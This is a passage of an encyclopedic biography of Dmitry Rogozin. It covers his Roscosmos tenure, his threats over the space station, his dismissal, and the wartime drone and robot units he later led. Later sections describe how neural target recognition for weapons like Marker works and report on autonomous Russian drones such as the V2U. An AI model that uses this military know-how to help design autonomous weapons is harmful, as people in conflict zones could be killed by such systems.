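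FEDOR returned to Earth in early September. Within days Dudorov said that it could not replace astronauts on spacewalks, as Roscosmos had intended, and would not fly again. He was already planning a successor to work outside the station. Rogozin said that the next models would have no legs and would gradually look less human, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Humanoid Robot Says It Wants to Build Robot Colonies in Space*. This undercut his 2014 argument that the human shape was the most versatile. No successor reached the station while he ran Roscosmos.

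FEDOR did better as publicity, at least until its Twitter account attacked two former cosmonauts who had said Russia was falling behind the United States in space. The Moscow Times reported in *Russia's Humanoid Space Robot Taken Off Twitter After Cosmonaut Spat* that the tweets accused the men, both by then members of parliament, of unprofessionalism and "drunkenness", and that the account soon disappeared. Android Technology's project page, *F.E.D.O.R*, lists display in the space pavilion at VDNKh, a Moscow exhibition park, as the purpose of the model the company supplied for the flight.

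### Rockets, modules and lost customers

In October 2018, less than five months after Rogozin took over, a Soyuz rocket carrying two people failed as its boosters separated. The escape system saved both, and they reached the International Space Station on another flight the following March. Roscosmos had no further crewed launch failures under Rogozin.

The long-delayed Nauka laboratory docked with the Russian part of the International Space Station in July 2021, but its thrusters then fired unexpectedly and tilted the whole station. Russia blamed a software fault. RUSI's *Decoupling Russia* lists the incident among those that damaged Roscosmos's reputation. The Vostochny launch site in the Far East, which Rogozin had championed since his years in government, was still behind schedule in 2019, and Putin reprimanded officials over it. RFE/RL's *Controversial Director Of Russian Space Agency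 Dismissed By Kremlin* describes a steady stream of reports of alleged corruption and theft at Roscosmos during his tenure.

Roscosmos's largest commercial loss under Rogozin was the income from flying NASA astronauts to the International Space Station. After NASA retired the space shuttle in 2011, its astronauts could get there only on Russian Soyuz capsules. In 2014 Rogozin responded to American sanctions by suggesting that the United States use a trampoline instead. In May 2020 Elon Musk's company SpaceX flew two NASA astronauts to the station, and Musk announced that "the trampoline is working". Rogozin could hardly have prevented the loss, because NASA had started paying for an American alternative long before he ran Roscosmos, but he had no new business to replace the income.

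Rogozin bears more responsibility for the contracts that collapsed after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. On 2 March he posted a video of workers at Baikonur covering the American, British and Japanese flags on a Soyuz rocket. The rocket was due to launch satellites for OneWeb, a London-based internet company part-owned by the British government. Rogozin demanded that the government sell its stake and that OneWeb guarantee the satellites would not be used for military purposes. OneWeb suspended its launches from Baikonur. He also stopped supplying rocket engines to the United States, saying the Americans could fly on "their broomsticks". In July the European Space Agency ended its cooperation with Russia on a Mars mission, days before Rogozin lost his job (Forrester, 2022, *Putin fires Roscosmos boss*). The war and the sanctions would probably have ended much of this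 business under any director, but Rogozin made it harder for customers to stay.

### Threats over the space station

On the day of the invasion, 24 February 2022, Rogozin responded to new American sanctions by asking on Twitter who would save the International Space Station from an uncontrolled fall onto the United States or Europe. He added that the 500-tonne structure might also come down on India or China. The threat had some technical basis, because Russian spacecraft regularly raised the station's orbit. But experts told *The Daily Telegraph* that without the Russian section the station could take years to fall.

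He then shared a video suggesting that Russia might leave the American astronaut Mark Vande Hei behind and detach the Russian modules. Vande Hei was due to return in a Soyuz with two cosmonauts at the end of March. NASA said on 18 March that the plan had not changed, and he came home on schedule. NASA's administrator, Bill Nelson, played down the threats: "That's just Dmitry Rogozin. He spouts off every now and then." He added that Rogozin had, in the end, worked with NASA, and that the professionals on both sides were working together as before.

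NASA objected more strongly in July, when three cosmonauts posed aboard the station with the flags of Russian-occupied Luhansk and Donetsk. Payload's *Moscow Removes Rogozin from Top Roscosmos Role* called the objection a rare rebuke of NASA's biggest partner.

SpaceWatch.Global (2022) concluded that none of the threats appeared to change Roscosmos's policy. In 2014 Rogozin had also threatened to withhold engines and to leave the station in 2020, and Russia did neither. Universe Today's *Dmitry Rogozin is no Longer the Head of Roscosmos* argued that for logistical reasons Russia could not simply withdraw, and that breaking all its space agreements would hurt its own economy. Ars Technica, quoted in Cowing's *Putin Has Fired Rogozin* (2022), judged most of the threats hollow but said they had damaged working relations.

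### The Sarmat missile

Roscosmos also made weapons. Its companies developed and built the Sarmat, an intercontinental missile designed to carry several nuclear warheads. Rogozin promoted it as energetically as he had once promoted robots. On 22 May 2022, a month after the missile's first full test flight, he said that 50 of them would soon be ready for combat and advised "aggressors" to speak to Russia more politely. Space War's *Putin dismisses Russian space chief Rogozin* reported that he claimed the same month that Russia could destroy the NATO countries in half an hour in a nuclear war.

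Six years earlier he had told students in Tomsk that he feared people would leave nuclear retaliation to machines. His publicity for the Sarmat missile covered its power and readiness but did not address who or what would order a launch. Like all such missiles, the Sarmat steers itself in flight, but it is not a combat robot in the usual Russian sense.

In June, as NATO leaders met in Madrid, Roscosmos published satellite images of the summit venue and of Western defence headquarters, which it labelled "decision-making centers" supporting Ukrainian nationalists. By then Rogozin was supporting the war with the civilian space programme's rockets, satellites and cosmonauts, but not with robots.

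### Dismissal

Putin dismissed Rogozin on 15 July 2022 and replaced him with Borisov, who had also succeeded him in the government four years earlier. The decree gave no reason. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the move did not reflect dissatisfaction with Rogozin's work and that he would get a new job "in due time", according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Space Chief Rogozin To Get New Job* (2022).

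In October Sergei Krikalev, a former cosmonaut who ran Roscosmos's human spaceflight programmes, confirmed that Rogozin's dismissal had been meant to ease tensions. Krikalev did not make the decision, but his account fits the timing and Rogozin's public quarrels with American astronauts. RUSI saw the dismissal as long overdue, but also part of a wider reshuffle. The trade minister, Denis Manturov, took over the arms industry from Borisov on the same day, and the Kremlin seemed to want quiet managers who could replace Western imports. The two explanations could both be true, and Rogozin was poorly suited to either aim. By December he still had no new state post.

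## The war in Ukraine and the Federation Council, since 2022

### Tsar's Wolves

After losing his post as head of Roscosmos in July 2022, Rogozin went to occupied Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, with a few assistants he called a technical group of military advisers. That autumn he reported that they had tested a "smart sight" for mortars. The group became Tsar's Wolves, which set up technical centres in Moscow and in the Donetsk and Zaporizhzhia regions to test new weapons. Most of these were drones and jamming equipment, according to *Russian «Senator» Rogozin Combined Remnants of PMC Bears, Tsar Wolves, Wagner*, a Ukrainian account by the Center for Journalist Investigations that relies heavily on Rogozin's own statements.

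Rogozin had no official position at the time, as Popular Science's *Russia’s robot tanklet is being pitched as an anti-armor tool* pointed out in early 2023. He could not order equipment for the army or decide which units received it. But he had contacts from more than six years of overseeing the arms industry, and state media quoted his Telegram channel.

Tsar's Wolves also had a combat wing of four BARS units, which belonged to Russia's army reserve. They fought in the Zaporizhzhia region in 2023 and suffered heavy losses around the village of Robotyne. After that, reports linking them to Rogozin gradually stopped, and two of their commanders gave interviews without mentioning him. The Center for Journalist Investigations concluded that the Defence Ministry had taken the units away from him. No published order confirms this, but the technical centre continued without the units.

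A Ukrainian strike on Donetsk wounded Rogozin on 21 December 2022, his 59th birthday. Yevgeny Prigozhin, who ran the Wagner mercenary company, dismissed Rogozin's activities at the front as publicity. Prigozhin was competing for the same publicity himself, but Rogozin's next project made the charge somewhat more credible.

### Marker before the war

On 15 January 2023 Rogozin announced that his group would test Marker, an uncrewed ground vehicle, in Ukraine. The Foundation for Advanced Research Projects had developed it with Android Technology, the maker of FEDOR, and unveiled it in 2019. Marker was a three-tonne test bed for driving, target recognition and group control. Other companies were expected to build weapons using what the developers learned.

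The first version carried a machine gun and two anti-tank missiles, according to Rovery in *Russia's FPI unveils Marker armed UGV*. An operator could choose the target by remote control, or a nearby soldier could choose it by aiming a weapon whose sight sent the target's position to the vehicle. In the long term, the developers wanted a vehicle that could carry out tasks far from its operator, with neural networks helping it to make decisions, Samuel Bendett wrote in an article for the Modern War Institute.

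In late 2021 several Marker vehicles drove themselves through a forest, finding their own routes to a destination set by the operator. In January 2022, while Rogozin still ran Roscosmos, state media described Marker patrolling a spaceport alongside small drones. The developers also tested it as a defence against small drones shortly before the invasion.

These were reasonable tests of navigation and guard duty. Bendett told Popular Science that the environment had been rather controlled, even in the forest. He said he knew of no real combat stress test, although there could have been classified ones.

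### Recognising a Leopard

On 25 January 2023 the United States and Germany promised Ukraine Abrams and Leopard tanks. The next day Rogozin presented the Marker combat robot as the answer to them. On 2 February he said the first four had reached Donbas "strictly on schedule". According to TASS's *Four Russian combat robots arrive in Donbass, says ex-space chief*, his specialists were loading target images, testing ways for the robots to fight as a group, and fitting "powerful anti-tank armament".

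Rogozin did not explain how the target images would work. Engineers usually collect thousands of pictures of a Leopard from different angles and distances, in daylight and in infrared, and label each one. They train a neural network on these pictures to distinguish a Leopard from a lorry, then install it in the vehicle. The network checks each frame from the vehicle's camera and gives anything that looks like a Leopard a confidence score. If the score passes a set threshold, the software reports a target and can keep the gun pointed at it. A simpler method compares the camera's view directly with stored pictures, but this fails more easily when the tank is turned or half hidden.

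Western tanks were in one respect a sensible choice of target. Both armies used Soviet-designed tanks, so recognising a T-72 would not show which side it belonged to, whereas a Leopard was almost certainly Ukrainian. But crews hide their tanks under nets and branches, and mud changes their appearance. If the engineers set the recognition threshold low, the machine may mistake a tractor for a tank, but if they set it high, it may miss real tanks. Bendett found that little was known about Rogozin's data sets or how well they worked.

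It was also unclear who would decide to fire. In his Modern War Institute article, Bendett wrote that Marker might be remote-controlled, or might drive itself with a human either in the loop or on the loop. Software that recognises tanks could be used in all three cases, so Rogozin's promise that Marker would find and destroy Leopards did not necessarily mean it would be an autonomous weapon. Bendett thought remote control was likely because it would reduce the risk of losing the few vehicles that existed.

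### Marker in Donbas

Ukraine disputed that the vehicles had arrived. The National Resistance Center, a Ukrainian Defence Ministry site, said that a video of the delivery showed a garage in Taganrog, a Russian city near the border, beside a university building that housed the foundation. It called Marker's part in the war a fantasy meant to raise Russian morale. The site exists partly to counter Russian propaganda, so it had a motive to dispute the delivery, but it did name a specific place. Even if the location is right, the vehicles could have gone on to Donbas later.

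Bendett mostly believed the account of the delivery but expected little to come of it. He thought the first trials would take place well behind the lines, because Ukrainian drones watched the front closely. He thought the reconnaissance version made the most sense. It could stay behind a wall and send up a drone on a power cable to 150 metres, from where Rogozin said the drone would see 15 to 20 kilometres. With the cable, the drone would also not need a radio link, which an enemy could jam.

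Bendett considered a duel with modern tanks much less plausible, though he thought Marker might serve as a dug-in gun that fired when a target came within range. If it broke down under fire, soldiers might have to retrieve it, which would defeat the purpose of sending a robot. He suspected that the deployment was due at least partly to Rogozin's self-promotion, and that it owed more to "a crafty former bureaucrat with the right connections" than to a proper Defence Ministry test.

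There is no readily available confirmed account from the years since of Marker destroying a tank, or fighting at all. Rogozin's later projects relied mainly on cheap drones.

### Senator for Zaporizhzhia

Russia declared the Zaporizhzhia region annexed in September 2022, although its army had not captured the regional capital. In September 2023 Yevgeny Balitsky, who headed the Russian administration of the occupied part, appointed Rogozin to the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament. Each region has two seats there, and its governor fills one of them. Ukraine does not recognise the annexation, and Ukrainian writers usually put Rogozin's title of senator in quotation marks.

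Rogozin joined the committee on defence and security, which examines bills on the armed forces before the chamber votes on them but does not choose weapons or sign contracts. The seat gave him an official platform again, but far less power over arms than he had as deputy prime minister.

In June 2024, Rogozin attacked what he called "drone mania" in the arms industry. He complained on Telegram that everyone in Russia was now making drones, "which means no one is again". He wanted the state to pick a few specialist centres for motors, antennas, cameras and jam-resistant electronics, and to build a small number of standard drones from interchangeable parts. He argued that mass-producing first-person-view (FPV) drones, small machines that a pilot flies by watching live video, would not change the course of the war. He said troops needed long-range guns and precise shells more, and that drones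 would "never replace artillery", according to *Drones Will Never Replace Artillery* (2024), a Russian news report on the post.

This was more cautious than his view in 2016, when he told students that the future belonged to robotics and uncrewed aircraft. His complaint about duplication was fair, but Russia benefited from the disorder he disliked. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes how volunteers in garages designed the Molniya, a foam and plywood strike drone that at first cost about $300. The state paid for mass production only after the drone had worked in combat. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s, compared with 400 of the far more expensive Lancet.

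### BARS-Sarmat

At the end of August 2024, two months after complaining about drone mania, Rogozin announced that the General Staff had issued a directive creating Russia's first volunteer detachment for robotic systems. The army registered it as BARS-37 and placed it under the Airborne Troops. It is also called Sarmat, which is both Rogozin's call sign and the name of the missile he had promoted at Roscosmos. Rogozin commanded the detachment, which closely resembled the experimental unit he had proposed in 2014 to test robots in conditions close to combat.

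BARS-Sarmat grew by absorbing other groups. By mid-November 2024 it had taken in what was left of Tsar's Wolves, former Wagner fighters, and the Bears, a mercenary unit that had recently served in Burkina Faso. It also included the Archangel network of schools for drone operators and a new women's drone unit. The groups kept their own names and flags. Most of the advertised jobs were for engineers, instructors and operators, and the unit promised recruits it would not send them into trenches or assaults.

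Rogozin said that engineers bring a product to BARS-Sarmat's testing grounds, and the unit's soldiers then use it at the front with the Airborne Troops. He said the unit then sends a technical conclusion to the Defence Ministry and the Ministry of Industry and Trade, which decide what to do next, so Rogozin can recommend a weapon but not buy it. The unit also develops equipment, so it may sometimes be judging its own work. Neither its conclusions nor the ministries' responses are readily available, so outsiders cannot tell how often its advice leads to an order.

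The publicly known products are fairly simple. They include the Shtorm, a drone that carries either three kilograms of explosives or a net, and a flame-throwing drone from Archangel's Crimean centre, tested with the unit's support. In August 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, passed on a Russian military blogger's report that BARS-Sarmat was adapting munitions for particular tasks. Its operators were practising with loads of up to seven kilograms on drones such as the Molniya-2, according to *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update, August 25, 2025* (Raynus, Yacht and colleagues, 2025).

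By 2026 the unit had become a "special purpose centre" and moved into the Unmanned Systems Forces, a new branch of the military that Russia set up in 2025. On 16 February 2026 Rogozin announced that it was recruiting again and taking on more roles. ISW's assessment of that day lists its main parts:

- The Dnepr and Stalingrad detachments fly drones against targets up to 30 to 35 kilometres away.
- Bagration intercepts Ukrainian drones with other drones.
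- Ustinov builds and modifies equipment in light of experience at the front.

The centre was also creating a role it called "soldier technologist", which ISW thought was meant to help introduce new drones across the army. ISW considered BARS-Sarmat a key research organisation that develops and tests drones and tactics before other units adopt them. It had also seen reports of a plan to reorganise the centre and at least five drone regiments into six brigades. Much of this description comes from the centre's own Telegram channel, which it was using to attract recruits.

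In spring 2026 a Ukrainian drone regiment called Raid attacked the unit's base on the Azov coast of the Zaporizhzhia region. The regiment reported hitting living quarters and workshops that produced and equipped drones, uncrewed ground vehicles and jamming equipment. According to Ukrinform's *Ukraine’s USFs strike facilities of key Russian drone developer*, the regiment put the unit's strength at up to a brigade and ranked it among the most dangerous drone organisations in the Russian army. The regiment had reason to exaggerate the importance of its target, and the report did not say how much equipment the strike destroyed. The report is still one of the few outside indications that the unit works on ground robots as well as drones.

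### Shooting down drones

Air defence became a larger part of Rogozin's public role in the summer of 2026, as Ukrainian drones reached further behind the front. Lenta.ru (2026) reported that in June he called for Russia to destroy every site from which Ukraine launches drones. In July he published footage of his unit shooting down long-range drones, which the news site Bloknot (2026) described as equipped with AI.

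The best-documented case is from 3 September. Two Ukrainian drones approached a convoy carrying fuel to Sevastopol in occupied Crimea, on a road guarded by pickup trucks from the Ustinov detachment. The head of the escort told the drivers to speed up, and the crews shot both drones down with paired machine guns and rifles, according to the regional news site Yuzhny Federalny (2026). Rogozin was the source for the story, and the unit filmed one of the two hits.

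He identified the drones as Hornet-2s, which can guide themselves to a target. Jamming does little against them because they don't need a pilot for the last part of the flight. Defenders have to physically hit them, which is why the robot unit was using machine guns.

On 20 August 2026 Bloknot reported that Rogozin had signed his third contract with the Defence Ministry. It called him the only Russian senator to have joined the armed forces since the invasion. He was still a senator and commander in early September, and no report of a later change is readily available.

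### Rubicon

The ministry favored another unit over Rogozin's. In August 2024, the month of the BARS-Sarmat directive, it set up the Rubicon Center for Advanced Unmanned Technologies. Like Rogozin's unit, Rubicon took in volunteers, but the ministry chose experienced drone formations and put them under regular command. Rubicon became the leading unit of the Unmanned Systems Forces.

Both centres fight, train operators and develop equipment. Raynus and colleagues note that Rubicon has reportedly designed naval drones to attack Ukrainian ports and other maritime targets. The centres differ mainly in emphasis. BARS-Sarmat presents itself as an engineering bureau at the front, while Rubicon's strength, in Bondar's account, is spreading methods that work. Its operators also travel to sectors of the front, open local drone schools and teach the units there the latest tactics.

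There is better evidence for Rubicon's effect than for that of BARS-Sarmat. Ukrainian units reported abrupt changes in Russian tactics, with operators hunting the antennas, satellite terminals and supply routes on which Ukraine's drones depended. No comparable account shows BARS-Sarmat changing the fighting in a sector. This doesn't prove that Rogozin's unit matters little, because development work is harder to see from the Ukrainian side.

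### The V2U drone and Rogozin's views on AI

Russia's most autonomous known weapon is a drone called the V2U. It carries a warhead of up to three kilograms and can fly 40 to 60 kilometres, or over 100 with a petrol engine. Bondar concluded that it was likely fully autonomous, mainly because of what Ukrainian specialists found in captured drones. Those from June and July 2025 had mobile network modems, through which an operator could have contacted them, but those from October and November had no means of external communication. The later drones had a powerful Nvidia computer, which reportedly ran a neural network for finding targets in camera images, the kind of software Marker would have needed to recognise a Leopard.

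If that is right, nobody can approve or call off a V2U's attack after launch, making it a fully autonomous weapon, although a person still decides where and when to launch it. Bondar also cites an incident from May 2025, when seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. This is weaker evidence than the missing modems, because drones captured a month later could still communicate, so an operator might have intervened.

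Most Russian drones are less independent. The defence minister, Andrei Belousov, said in June 2026 that they used AI to lock on to targets and to navigate, Vedomosti (2026) reported. With the Molniya, for example, the operator picks out a target, and the drone then follows that patch of the image by itself, even if jamming cuts the link. The drone does not identify what it is following, so the operator has to judge whether the target is a tank or a tractor.

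The technology may be advancing. In September 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in using neural networks on drones, and described both the V2U and a new Molniya as autonomous. He added that Russian systems could recognise a soldier by the presence of a weapon. RT (2026), a Russian state broadcaster, publicised his remarks, but they came from the Ukrainian side, and from someone with long experience of examining Russian drones.

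No public evidence ties Rogozin to the V2U drone. Raynus and colleagues reported in August 2025 that its developer and manufacturer were unknown, and Bondar's account of it does not mention him. The closest documented link between his unit and weapons with some autonomy is the Molniya-2, which his operators have used in training.

Rogozin once promised a system that could strike "on its own", but he has said little lately about AI in Russian weapons. His reported remarks from 2026 are about Ukrainian drones and how to shoot them down. No readily available statement from 2025 or 2026 gives his view on whether a Russian drone should be allowed to choose its own target.
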